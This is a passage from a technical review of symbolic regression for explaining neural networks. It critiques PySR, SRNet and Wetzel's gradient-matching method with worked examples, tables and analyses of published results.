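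The user still has to pick one formula from the front, and an automatic rule can pick badly. If PySR has not yet found x₁x₂ in the two-pixel example, the best formulas of complexity 1, 3, 5 and 7 are 0.25, 0.5x₁, (x₁ + x₂)/3 and 0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 0.25, with errors of 0.1875, 0.125, 0.083 and 0.0625. Only the last two are within 1.5 times the lowest error, and PySR would select (x₁ + x₂)/3 because it has the higher score of the two. Since x₁x₂ has a complexity of 3 and no error, it replaces every formula on the front except the constant once PySR finds it. The recommended formula can therefore change completely from one iteration to the next.

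The measure of fitness matters just as much. The sum x₁ + x₂ does as well as the best linear formula on correlation, which ignores scale and offset. Under the mean absolute error, the constant 0 does as well as any linear formula. It is wrong by 1 on one input in four, an average of 0.25, and the linear formula is wrong by 0.25 every time. A search that minimized absolute error would therefore gain nothing by moving from a constant to a weighted sum of the pixels. The same could happen with an output unit that is close to 0 on nine images in ten, where the constant 0 already has a low absolute error. PySR uses the squared error by default, but it accepts other measures and lets the user give some images more weight.

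A number called the random seed determines the random choices in the initial formulas, tournaments and mutations. Two PySR runs are certain to give the same result only if the user fixes the seed and turns off parallel computation. Even then, the choice between x₁ and x₃ is just as arbitrary. Comparing runs with different seeds, as suggested above for Rowland's polynomial, is more informative than fixing the seed.

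### Why many inputs defeat the search

In *Classification on MNIST*, posted in October 2022, the PySR user zsz00 (2022) used PySR to predict handwritten digits, as numbers from 0 to 9, from all 784 pixels of about 5,000 images. The longest formula in the output has a complexity of 20, uses seven pixels, and has a mean squared error of 4.665. If the ten digits are equally common, the variance of the labels is 8.25, so the formula's R² is about 0.43. With all 60,000 images, the search became very slow and the results got worse.

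Using digit labels as the target made the problem harder than necessary. A label is not a quantity, and when an image could be a 1 or a 9, the formula is pushed towards 5. One output unit of a trained network would have been a more sensible target. Other difficulties in the results are unrelated to the labels. From complexity 18 to 20, each added piece lowers the error by less than 1%, so there is no natural point at which to stop. The formulas also contain expressions such as sin(x₄₈₄) and sin(sin(x₄₃₇)). For a pixel that is either 0 or 1, sin(x) equals about 0.84x. Multiplying by a constant adds two pieces to a formula and a sine adds only one, so the sines are probably shorter substitutes for coefficients rather than signs of wave patterns in the digits.

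The developer replied that MNIST has too many dimensions for pure symbolic regression, because the number of combinations grows so fast, and suggested training a network with a special structure instead. One small network would process patches of perhaps nine pixels, and a second would turn the sum of its outputs into a classification. PySR could then search for a formula for each small network separately. Nine pixels allow only 2,002 terms up to degree five, which makes the search manageable. But the formulas would describe the new network, and someone who wants to understand an existing classifier usually can't choose its structure.

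Suppose the two-pixel unit is placed in a full image of 784 pixels, and the search has already found 0.5x₁. To reach x₁x₂ in one step, the polynomial-only program must choose to add a pixel to the term, which is one of seven kinds of change, and then choose x₂ from the 784 pixels. If all choices are equally likely, this takes about 5,500 attempts on average. A search that tries millions of formulas can make that many attempts for each new pixel, as long as each correct step lowers the error enough for the new formula to survive.

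Some units offer no such steps. Consider a unit that is 1 when exactly one of two pixels is black, with all four combinations again equally common. Neither pixel alone is correlated with the unit, so a formula with only one of them is no better than a constant. The error starts to fall only when both pixels are in the formula, and there are 306,936 pairs to choose from. If the unit depended on three pixels in the same way, there would be about 80 million triples. A separate problem is that a population can fill up with near-copies of one formula that differ only in which neighbouring pixel they use.

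How many inputs are too many depends on the problem. PySR's *Toy Examples with Code* warns that even ten may be too many for a typical search. In *Comparison of symbolic regression algorithms in Star/galaxy/quasar separation* (2026), two search programs that had to keep their formulas short broke down when the number of inputs rose from one to six. Some searches succeed with far more. *Ab Initio Nonparametric Variable Selection for Scalable Symbolic Regression with Large p* (Ye and Li, 2024) tested 19 methods on 100 physics formulas with two to nine inputs, adding 50 irrelevant inputs for each real one, for a total of 102 to 459. Each method ran ten times on each problem. Without noise, uDSR, which uses a neural network to propose formulas, recovered the true formula in 36.6% of runs, and Operon, a genetic programming system, in 18.1%.

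Ye and Li mainly propose screening the inputs before the search. They fit a large collection of decision trees several times, rank the inputs by how often the trees use them, and pass only the top group to the search. Screening raised uDSR's success rate to 71.8% and Operon's to 27.4%. But when they added noise with a tenth of the signal's variance, uDSR's success rate fell to 7.4% even with screening, and Operon's fell to zero with or without it.

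The same image always gives the same network output, so the output has no random noise. But for a search restricted to short formulas, whatever a short formula cannot express may act much like noise. Rowland's polynomial leaves at least 36% of the variance unexplained, far more than the noise that made Operon fail. Ye and Li's problems are also easier than MNIST because a few inputs completely determine the answer and the irrelevant inputs are independent of them. According to *Introduction to Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (2025), genetic programming can pick out a few relevant inputs from many, but it scales badly when the formula itself has to contain many inputs. A formula for a classifier's unit may well need many pixels.

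*DeepPySR* (Chen, Vinsen and colleagues, 2026) changes the search itself by adding a mutation to PySR's engine that removes inputs from formulas and becomes more frequent as the search goes on. On a medical data set with 125 inputs, the ordinary search stalled at a mean squared error of about 19, while the modified one reached 1.4. The difference is smaller in the study's main comparison, where the full new method had an R² of 0.525 and PySR had 0.370. This is still a clear improvement, though the full method includes other changes besides the mutation.

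Language models can take over the job of proposing terms. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026), a language model suggests about five terms at a time, based on a description of the variables and a record of which earlier terms survived. Least squares sets the coefficients, as in EPR. The program then sets each coefficient to zero in turn, measures how much the error on separate data rises, and keeps the six terms with the largest effect. The method can handle many inputs because the language model picks those that seem relevant, so the formula doesn't have to start from all of them. *GESR* (2026) uses the language model BERT to guide mutations, and reports that the advantage over unguided evolution is small with one input and grows with more.

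This might not help much with pixels. A language model can apply what it knows about medicine to names like "blood pressure" or "dose", but it has no such knowledge to apply to "pixel 437". It could use the pixels' positions, for example to propose terms along the strokes of a 7, but those terms would reflect how people think a 7 looks, which may differ from what the network's unit responds to. The least-squares step would reject terms that don't fit, but it couldn't supply odd combinations that the language model never proposed.

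### Choosing terms without evolution

Greedy selection, also known as forward stepwise regression, is another way to choose terms. It starts with a constant. At each step, it tries every available term, adds the one that lowers the error most, and refits the coefficients. It stops when the formula is long enough. Apart from exact ties, it gives the same answer every time. Davidson and colleagues compared their evolutionary method with stepwise regression.

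For polynomials of degree 2 over all MNIST pixels, choosing ten terms greedily takes ten passes through 308,505 terms, or about 3.1 million checks. A default PySR run tries about as many formulas. Each check also takes little compute, because it mainly requires the correlation between a term and the remaining error. In the two-pixel example, greedy selection would find x₁x₂ on its first pass. It would also solve the unit that is 1 when exactly one pixel is black, with R² rising from 1/3 for x₁x₂ alone to 1/2 after adding x₁ and 1 after adding x₂. A variant that needs fewer checks, because it builds products only from pixels it has already chosen, would fail on that unit for the same reason that evolutionary search has difficulty.

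The lasso chooses all the terms at once. It minimizes the squared error plus a penalty λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which drives most coefficients to exactly zero. Given the terms x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ for the two-pixel unit, with no penalty on the constant, it keeps only the product for every λ below 0.375. The penalty also shrinks the remaining coefficients. At λ = 0.1 the product's coefficient is 0.73 instead of 1, so practitioners commonly refit the chosen terms by ordinary least squares. When several neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, the lasso tends to keep one of them somewhat arbitrarily, as an evolutionary search does. The elastic net, which also penalizes squared coefficients, tends to spread the weight over all of them.

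Chen and colleagues compared PySR with an elastic net, among other methods. The elastic net did better on two data sets of wine ratings with 11 inputs, with an R² of 0.328 against 0.308 for red wine and 0.237 against 0.186 for white. PySR did much better on students' mathematics grades, with 0.948 against 0.815, and on a physics formula with seven inputs, which it recovered almost perfectly while the elastic net reached only 0.079. An evolutionary search is worth using when the target has a structure that the other method's terms cannot express. Giving an elastic net the right products as inputs would narrow that gap.

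Greedy selection and the lasso both need the full list of terms in advance. With 60,000 images, the values of all terms of degree 2 take up about 74 gigabytes, which a large computer can hold, and a sample of 5,000 images needs only about 6. At degree 3 even the sample would need 1.6 terabytes, and at degree 5 the full list would be far too large to store. An evolutionary search doesn't need the list, so it can reach a product of five pixels directly, though it tries only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. For a formula of degree 2, greedy selection or the lasso is the better starting point. At degree 5, the most practical approach may be to use one of them to choose a few dozen pixels, then evolve products of those.

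## Evolving a formula for every hidden layer: SRNet

Earlier methods fitted a surrogate to a whole model and ignored its layers. *What's inside the black-box?* (Evans, Xue and Zhang, 2019) used genetic programming to evolve the surrogates. According to the survey *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024), these are decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple tests. *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2019) fitted formulas by gradient descent instead of evolution. The formulas use a family of functions that turn into exponentials, logarithms or polynomials as a few parameters change, and the method is intended for models with a small to moderate number of inputs. *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models* (Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva,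 2020) evolved a separate formula for each prediction. Its program, GPX, samples 1,000 points around one input and fits a formula to the model's outputs there. LIME, a widely used method, does the same with a weighted sum. On ten classification data sets, GPX's formulas agreed with the model at 90% of the nearby points on average, and LIME's at 66%.

*Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) presents SRNet, a program that evolves a formula for every layer of a network at the same time and chains the formulas together. In principle, a reader could then follow the computation from the inputs to the output one layer at a time.

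### Formulas on a grid

SRNet stores formulas in a format called Cartesian genetic programming, which grew out of a method for designing digital circuits, according to *Evolution of Activation Functions for Deep Learning-Based Image Classification* (2022). The format is a grid of numbered nodes. Each node has a few whole numbers that specify an operation and the earlier nodes or inputs it applies to. In this small example, the inputs x₀ and x₁ have the numbers 0 and 1:

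| Node | Operation | Takes its inputs from | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | add | 0 and 1 | x₀ + x₁ |
| 3 | subtract | 0 and 1 | x₀ − x₁ |
| 4 (output) | multiply | 2 and 1 | (x₀ + x₁)x₁ |

Node 3 currently has no effect. If a mutation changes the first source of node 4 from 2 to 3, node 3 becomes part of the formula, which is then (x₀ − x₁)x₁. Mutations can therefore alter an unused part of the grid for many generations without changing the formula, until another mutation connects that part to the output. Standard versions encourage this by keeping the offspring when it scores the same as its parent. Several nodes can also use the same earlier node, so the grid stores a repeated expression only once, whereas PySR's trees normally need a copy for each use.

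Each of SRNet's grids has ten rows, ten columns and only one adjustable constant. Besides arithmetic, the nodes can compute squares, square roots, sines, cosines, tangents, logarithms and exponentials, so most of SRNet's formulas are not polynomials.

### One function for a whole layer

Let hᵢ be the list of values that SRNet's formulas give for the units in layer i. SRNet computes them as

hᵢ = wᵢ · fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + bᵢ.

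The evolved function fᵢ returns a single number. The lists wᵢ and bᵢ contain one scale and one offset for each unit, so all units in a layer share the same function and differ only in these two numbers.

Evolution searches for f, and a numerical method finds w and b. For small layers, Luo and colleagues use Newton's method, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the error. The squared error is exactly quadratic in w and b, so one step is enough. For wide layers, they use L-BFGS, which approximates Newton's method without storing every second derivative.

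Each candidate in the population contains one grid per layer. SRNet first picks the best first-layer formula in the whole population. It feeds that formula's output into all the second-layer formulas, picks the best of those, and continues this way to the last layer. The chosen formulas become the parent of the next generation, so a good second-layer formula can survive even if the first-layer formula in its candidate was bad. However, SRNet picks the first-layer formula only for its match to the first layer, although one with a slightly worse match might give the later formulas more useful input.

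Sharing one function f among a layer's units is a much stronger restriction than the choice of operations. With the best scale and offset, a unit's R² is the square of its correlation with f, so all units can have a high R² only if their values are close to linearly related. This is the case if the layer has one unit, or if all its units respond to the same weighted sum and stay within the nearly straight middle part of the sigmoid, but not if one unit detects a horizontal stroke and another a loop.

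The best possible f, however long its formula, is the layer's first principal component, the weighted combination of the units that accounts for the most variance. If a layer has n uncorrelated units with equal variance, f can account for at most 1/n of the total variance. For the ten output units of a digit classifier, where one unit is near 1, the others are near 0, and all digits are equally common, f can account for at most one ninth.

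Getting the class right is less demanding than matching the values. If each class has the score w·f + b, with its own w and b, the winning class depends only on f. A formula for a digit classifier would therefore have to sort all images into ten intervals of f, one for each digit. zsz00 gave PySR a similar task, with poor results, but SRNet could choose the order of the digits.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) gets around the limit by using PySR to fit a separate formula to each principal component of a network's second-to-last layer. The network predicts the binding energies of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. Two of the formulas, combined by linear regression, predicted the binding energies with a typical error of about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the standard textbook formula.

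### Tests on known functions

For the regression tests, Luo and colleagues trained twelve small networks on data from known formulas. Six of the formulas were common test problems for symbolic regression, and six were physical laws. The networks had two or three hidden layers of three to five sigmoid units. The team then ran SRNet 30 times on each network.

The SRNet paper takes errors below 0.1 in the hidden layers as evidence that the formulas represent those layers. This is a weak standard for sigmoid units. A unit whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.083, so a formula that always outputs 0.5 would pass. Most of the published errors are far lower, but a few are around 0.03 to 0.05, and it is unclear how good those fits are without the units' variances.

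One network learned the function 2 sin(x)cos(y), with x and y between −1 and 1. SRNet's formula for the whole network is

1.69 sin(x) − 0.01y + 0.0021.

The formula has in effect replaced cos(y) with its average over the training range, since that average is 0.84 and twice that is 1.68. The formula still accounts for about 97% of the variance of the true function, but a reader would wrongly conclude that y hardly matters and would miss that x and y act jointly.

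The network may have missed the factor too, but even then the formula would not describe it closely. The formula's mean squared error is 0.069 against the network's output but works out at about 0.021 against the true function, so the formula is closer to the function the network was supposed to learn than to the network itself.

Something similar happened when Luo and colleagues compared SRNet with LIME and with MAPLE, another method that fits a simple model around each input, over a range five times as wide as the training data. LIME stayed closest to the network, while SRNet's formulas tended towards the true functions. Luo and colleagues count this in SRNet's favour. It would help someone looking for a physical law, but it is an error if the goal is to understand the network. They also suggest using SRNet's formulas to diagnose a network's wrong predictions, but their example is the formula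 above, and a network that had learned cos(y) correctly would fail that check.

### Substituting one layer into the next

A formula in the original inputs requires substituting each layer's formula into the next. Another of the networks, with two hidden layers, learned 3 + 2.13 ln|x|. SRNet's formula for it is easiest to read in three steps:

u = |x| ln(x²) / (x + 1.20)

t = tan(0.061(1 − 0.19u)² + 0.084u − 0.044)

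y = 4.49 sin(6.70(0.51t + 0.27) / (t + 0.63)²) + 7.90

Written out in full, y contains x twelve times, because t appears twice in y, u appears twice in t, and x appears three times in u. Few readers would recognise it as a logarithm with a constant added. Very close to x = −1.2, the denominator of u reaches zero and the tangent runs through infinitely many cycles, which a sigmoid network cannot do. The 200 data points were spread from −50 to 50, about half a unit apart on average, so this behaviour would hardly have affected the error.

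Substituting each layer's formula into the next multiplies the length of the expression. In a network with three hidden layers, the second-layer formula uses values from the first layer three times, the third-layer formula uses values from the second three times, and the output formula uses values from the third twice. The full expression therefore contains 3 · 3 · 2 = 18 copies of the first-layer formula. Luo and colleagues print "Too long" in their results table and move the full expression to an appendix.

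That first-layer formula had only two inputs, whereas *SymbolNet*'s formula for the digit 0 uses more than thirty pixels and has a complexity of 129. Eighteen copies of a formula that long would have a complexity of over 2,300. Leaving the formulas unsubstituted, as in the three steps above, helps only if the intermediate quantities mean something, and it is hard to say what u and t stand for.

### Tests on classifiers

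The five classification networks were larger, with two or three hidden layers of 100 to 200 units. They classified tabular data on incomes, AIDS cases, mushrooms, breast cancer and cars. Luo and colleagues did not test any image data.

They fitted SRNet to the network's outputs on points near its decision boundary rather than on the original data, which can be too sparse to show where the network switches from one class to another. To get these points, they drew random points within the range of the training data, passed them through the network, and kept those closest to the boundary. They measured distance from the boundary by summing |pₖ − 1/C| over all classes, where pₖ is the network's probability for class k and C is the number of classes. With two classes, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give a distance of 0.1, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.98. For the income data, they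 kept 1,000 points.

The measure works well for two classes but not for ten. If a digit classifier gives an image a probability of 0.5 for a 4 and 0.5 for a 9, the image lies on the boundary between them, yet its distance is 1.6, close to the maximum of 1.8 for a completely confident answer. The measure would favour images that could be any digit. Random points in pixel space also look like noise.

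This table gives the share of test points on which each method reproduced the network's class, averaged over 30 runs:

| Data | LIME | MAPLE | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 71.3% | 92.1% | 100% |
| AIDS | 90.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Mushrooms | 93.8% | 98.2% | 75.6% |
| Breast cancer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cars | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that SRNet is better than LIME and MAPLE on most of the tasks, but on the test points it beats both only on the income data. The methods cannot be separated on the last two data sets. SRNet has a harder task, because it has to describe the whole boundary with one set of formulas, while LIME and MAPLE fit a new model around each point.

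The income result looks like the strongest, and the formula uses only three features. With s = capital gain + race − relationship, where race and relationship are numerical codes for categories, the score for an income above $50,000 is

−14.16 − (0.42 − 0.00043s) / (0.489 + 0.0025s).

The score for an income below $50,000 is 14.57 plus about 1.1 times the same fraction. For any realistic person the fraction lies between −0.2 and 0.9, so the first score stays near −14 or −15 and the second near 15. The printed formula therefore puts everyone below $50,000, whatever the values of the three features. It could match the network at every point in the sample only if the network also gave the same answer at every point, which would mean the sample never crossed the boundary. But LIME and MAPLE scored lower, and a sample with a single class should have been easy for them, so the printed formula may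 instead contain a mistake. Either way, the 100% is poor evidence that the network relies on these three features.

On the mushroom data, SRNet produced the formula gill colour + stalk shape − stalk root − population, again using numerical codes for categories. All four features have the same weight, probably more because of the search than the network, since a grid with one adjustable constant can't easily give each feature its own weight. Luo and colleagues attribute the low score to the 22 input features, which leave 1,000 points spread very thinly. An MNIST image has about 36 times as many inputs. But MAPLE reached 98% on the mushroom data, so the restriction to one short shared function is probably at least as important.

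### Later work

Later work mostly gave up on describing every layer with one function. In *Toward Symbolic Regression Based Model Transform for Convolutional Neural Network*, Seo, Roh and Gwon (2023) applied Cartesian genetic programming to the filters of convolutional networks, which are small sets of weights that the network applies to one patch of an image after another. Two of SRNet's developers, Qiang Lu and Jake Luo, moved from explanation to compression. In *Refining Neural Network with Symbolic Regression* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025), they replace one chosen module with an evolved formula and retrain the rest of the network. They report fewer parameters with equal or better accuracy, on convolutional networks as well as ordinary ones. *Accelerating Graph-based Tracking Tasks with Symbolic Regression* (2024) applies the same procedure to one block after another in a network for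 particle physics, and *SymTorch* (2026), covered below, is a software package for such replacements.

Retraining makes the combined system more accurate, but the remaining layers adapt to the formula's errors. Good accuracy after retraining therefore doesn't show that the original module computed anything similar to the formula.

Physicists have continued to fit formulas to neural networks to understand them, usually with inputs that already have a meaning. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) uses PySR to approximate, in terms of measured properties of particle jets, the output of a network that classifies the jets. *Speak so a physicist can understand you!* (2024) does this for a small convolutional network used to study magnetic materials, fitting formulas to both its output and the few units in its narrowest layer. The inputs to these formulas are correlations between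 neighbouring spins, the tiny magnets that make up the material. Handwritten digits have no equally natural quantities between the pixels and the label.

An alternative is to train a network that is already a formula. In *MorphingNet* (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026), each unit is a function whose form changes continuously during training, for example from a power law to a sine, and a final step shortens the resulting formula. This avoids the slow search over structures. But explaining an existing classifier this way would still require fitting the new network to the classifier's outputs, and the resulting formula might not be faithful to the classifier. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) keeps the evolutionary search but matches a unit's gradients instead of its values.

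## Matching a unit's gradients instead of its values

A formula fitted to a unit's values has to reproduce any stretching and squashing the network applies to them, which may not interest a reader. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) proposed avoiding this by comparing the directions of gradients instead of values. A unit's gradient at a given input is the list of its rates of change with respect to each input variable. The journal version is titled *Closed-form interpretation of neural network classifiers with symbolic gradients* (2025).

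### A readable quantity behind a distortion

Suppose a unit's value is f(x) = φ(g(x)), where g has a short formula and φ is an invertible function of one variable. Because φ is invertible, different values of g give different values of f, and each can be worked out from the other. The network has then computed g but stores it in a distorted form.

Take g = x₁² + 2x₂², and let φ be the cube. The unit's value is

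x₁⁶ + 6x₁⁴x₂² + 12x₁²x₂⁴ + 8x₂⁶.

A polynomial fitted to the values needs four terms of degree six, and a reader could easily miss that they come from cubing a polynomial with two terms of degree two. A trained network's distortion is rarely as simple as a cube, so the fitted polynomial would usually be even longer.

Wetzel treats all invertible transformations of the same g as equivalent and searches for one that a person can read. This is a functional explanation, which identifies the quantity a unit depends on but not how the weights compute it.

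The gradient makes the search possible because of the chain rule. For every input xᵢ, the rate of change of f is φ′(g) times the rate of change of g, and the factor φ′(g) is the same for all inputs. Hence

∇f = φ′(g) ∇g,

where ∇ stands for the gradient. At the point (1, 0.5) in the example, g is 1.5 and its gradient is (2, 2). The gradient of f is (13.5, 13.5), which is 6.75 times as long but has the same direction. If φ is a decreasing function, the two gradients point in opposite directions, but then −g is just as readable as g and its gradient points the right way.

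To compare directions, the method divides each gradient by its own length. For a candidate formula T, the loss is the average over all data points of

‖ ∇f/‖∇f‖ − ∇T/‖∇T‖ ‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The loss is 0 if they are parallel everywhere, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are opposite. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.95, or an angle of about 18 degrees.

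Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) had already used the same chain-rule test for symbolic regression in *AI Feynman 2.0*. They train a network on data from an unknown law and look for a simpler function whose gradient is proportional to the network's. Once they find one, they can replace several variables with a single new one, which leaves an easier problem. They use the network only to find the law, whereas Wetzel aims to explain the network itself.

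### From parallel gradients back to the same quantity

The chain rule shows that equivalent functions have parallel gradients. The method also relies on the converse, that a formula whose gradients are parallel to the unit's must be equivalent to the unit. The idea behind the proof is that any movement through the input space that leaves g unchanged is at right angles to ∇g. If ∇f is parallel to ∇g, that movement doesn't change f either, so f can depend on x only through g. Wetzel constructs φ by taking its slope from the ratio of the two gradients and adding up the changes along a path, so that the change in φ(g) between any two points equals the change in f.

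The proof assumes that f and g have continuous gradients and that the inputs fill a region that is compact (closed and bounded) and simply connected (in one piece, with no holes that a loop could get caught on). Wetzel concedes that real data, such as images, often violate these assumptions, but expects the method to remain a good approximation.

These conditions are not quite enough. For example, let g = x₁x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and let f equal g + g² where both inputs are positive and g everywhere else. Both functions have continuous gradients, and the gradients are parallel at every point. But f is not a function of g, because g is 0.25 at both (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), while f is 0.3125 at the first point and 0.25 at the second. The points where g is 0.25 lie on two separate curves, and parallel gradients don't force f to have the same value on both. A product of two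 pixel values avoids this problem because pixels are never negative, but a longer formula may not.

The two-pixel unit from earlier, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), has the gradient (1, 1) wherever it is active. The sum x₁ + x₂ has the same gradient, but the product x₁x₂ has the gradient (x₂, x₁), which is parallel to (1, 1) only if the pixels are equal. Gradient matching would therefore select the sum on grey images. The sum reproduces the unit exactly when combined with φ(t) = max(0, t − 1), but the product does not.

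But a reader who sees only x₁ + x₂ would not learn that the unit needs ink at both pixels. A unit that computes min(1, x₁ + x₂) reaches its full value if either pixel is black, and its gradient has the same direction wherever it isn't zero. The difference between "both" and "either" lies entirely in φ. (Neither distortion is strictly invertible, since each has a flat stretch where the gradient vanishes.)

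Once g is known, φ is easy to recover because it has only one input. Plotting the unit's values against g shows the shape of φ, and an ordinary curve fit gives a formula. Wetzel recommends this second step for networks that predict quantities. It also restores any constant or threshold, which gradient matching can't determine because adding a constant to g doesn't change its gradient. A report on a polynomial found this way should include φ, both for the reader's sake and so that the R² of φ(g) against the unit can be compared with that of other surrogates.

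### How the search works

Wetzel's experiments use classifiers with two classes and a single output unit. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the network, then remove the sigmoid from its output, so that f is the output unit's pre-activation.
2. Drop every data point to which the full network gives a probability below 0.0001 or above 0.9999. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so training has had little influence on the gradient.
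3. Compute the gradient of f at each remaining point and scale it to length 1.
4. Run PySR's search engine with the loss above, computing the gradient of each candidate formula at the same points.

The probability limits correspond to pre-activations of about −9.2 and 9.2. The procedure can also use extra unlabelled points, since the network's gradient can be computed at any input, but the experiments did not use any. For a hidden unit, the method uses that unit's gradient instead.

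The networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and used the ELU activation function, which equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 otherwise. The ELU resembles the ReLU but has no kink, and it gave the cleanest gradients of the activation functions Wetzel compared. The formulas could contain up to 30 nodes and use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sines and exponentials.

Allowing only the first three operations would restrict the search to polynomials. Ordinary least squares would no longer give the coefficients, because the target is a direction, not a value. But for a fixed set of terms, the part of the polynomial's gradient perpendicular to the unit's gradient depends linearly on the coefficients, so a standard eigenvalue calculation could find the coefficients that minimize this part relative to the whole gradient. Only the fitting step of the polynomial-only search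 described earlier would need to change.

### Six known decision functions

For each of the first six experiments, Wetzel drew 10,000 points with two to six inputs, divided them into two classes with a known formula and added 1% noise. He trained a network to classify the points, then tested whether the search could recover the formula from the network's gradients.

For comparison, Wetzel ran symbolic classification, which uses the same search engine and settings but fits formulas directly to the labels, without a network. Its loss is max(0, 1 − yT(x)), where the label y is 1 or −1, so a formula T gets no penalty when T(x) has the same sign as y and a magnitude of at least 1.

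| | True boundary between the classes | Formula from the network's gradients | Search on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² = 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² | found |
| 2 | x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² = 5 | −0.712x₁ + x₂ | failed |
| 3 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) = 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) | found |
| 4 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ = 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃ (rescaled) | found |
| 5 | x₁ exp(−½(x₂² + x₃²)) = 1/5 | x₁ exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) | failed |
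| 6 | x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) = 1 | x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) | failed |

Wetzel counts four exact recoveries and two very good approximations for the gradient method, compared with three successes out of six for the search on the labels. A plausible reason is that a label shows only which side of the boundary a point is on, while a six-component gradient also shows how much each input matters there. The search on the labels also has to include the threshold in its formula, which the gradient method does not need to do.

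The result of experiment 2 is weaker than it looks. Wetzel argues that dividing the linear formula by 0.712 and squaring it gives x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², which is very close to the true function. The sign as printed would make the middle term −2.81x₁x₂, so the formula was presumably 0.712x₁ + x₂. Even then, the true function, (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂), is not a perfect square. It is negative between the lines x₁ = −x₂ and x₁ = −2x₂, and a square is never negative. Squaring is also invertible only if the quantity being squared keeps the same sign throughout.

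The approximation is nevertheless excellent when both inputs are positive. The true gradient's direction varies by only about three degrees there, and 0.712x₁ + x₂ stays between 1.56 and 1.59 along the true boundary, so the boundary is almost a straight line. The loss distinguishes a direction from its opposite, so the search could hardly have selected a linear formula unless most of the points lay on one side of zero. The formula is a good local description, but extending it to negative inputs gives the wrong function.

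In experiment 6 the search replaced a division with a subtraction. Wetzel regards this as a failure to learn the division and suggests that the formula is a Taylor approximation. A simpler explanation is that the formula correctly describes what the network learned. A fraction with a positive denominator equals 1 exactly when the numerator minus the denominator equals 0, so the two formulas have the same boundary and classify every point identically. The network was trained only on the classes, which don't favour the fraction, so it may well have learned the difference.

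These experiments compare the result with the formula that generated the data, so they don't settle whether the result describes the network. The labels determine only where the boundary is. Wetzel calls it an open question why a unit should contain the true quantity far from the boundary, where training provides only a weak signal.

In experiment 5, the correct formula was in a flat part of the Pareto front, where longer formulas bring little improvement, so someone who didn't already know the answer would have had little reason to choose it.

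### Two features that predict equally well

In Experiment 7, two features of the data, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, predict the class equally well, so the labels allow more than one explanation. The search on the labels returned x₁x₂ alone, while the search on the gradients of a network trained on the same labels returned x₁x₂ + x₃x₄.

Both results make sense. The search favors short formulas, so it tends to leave out a second feature that doesn't improve the classification. Training a network involves no penalty for length. At least in the first six experiments, the networks were trained with a penalty on squared weights and random dropout of units, both of which tend to make a network rely on several equally useful features instead of one.

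The formula x₁x₂ replicates the network's classifications but is not an interpretation of the network. When both products equal 1, reversing the sign of x₃ lowers the network's sum from 2 to 0, which could change its answer, but the formula still gives 1. Wetzel concludes that symbolic classification can stand in for interpretation only when there is a single concept that predicts the class. Either formula may be good enough as a compact classifier, but x₁x₂ would mislead anyone who wants to know which inputs this network uses.

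Strictly, the experiment counts only against formulas fitted to the labels, and an explanation of a unit would normally be fitted to the network's own outputs. If the network is accurate and the search uses only its predicted classes, those are practically the same as the labels and the same mistake can occur. Pre-activations contain more information. If the two products have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, x₁x₂ alone has an R² of (1 + ρ)/2 against their sum. For a correlation of 0.5 that is 0.75, so adding x₃x₄ would clearly improve a fit to the pre-activations. For a correlation of 0.95 the R² is already 0.975, and a preference for short formulas could easily exclude the second product. If the products are equal on all the data, the R² is 1 and no fit to values can detect the omission.

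*How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that an explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly and still mislead about which features the model uses. This can happen when the features missing from the explanation can be reconstructed from those it contains. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same point about ordinary correlated variables, and warns that race may be important in an explanation without being important to the model. Experiment 7 is a clear example of this problem, which fitting to the network's outputs reduces but does not remove.

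Comparing gradients can reveal the omission even if the products are always equal, because gradients describe what would happen if one input changed and the others didn't. In the earlier example of two identical neighbouring pixels, the unit's gradient is (2, 0), while the formula that uses the wrong pixel has the gradient (0, 2), at right angles to it.

### Hidden units without labels

Zakaria Patel and Wetzel apply the method to hidden units in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*. They use Siamese networks, which run several inputs through the same weights and compare the results. Each training example consists of three inputs: an anchor, a second input that shares some property with it, and a third that doesn't. Training pulls the hidden values of the first two together and pushes the third away until

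d(anchor, second) − d(anchor, third) + α

is no longer positive, where d is the squared distance and α is a fixed margin. Nobody tells the network what the shared property is. All the comparisons go through a single hidden unit, so that unit has to encode it.

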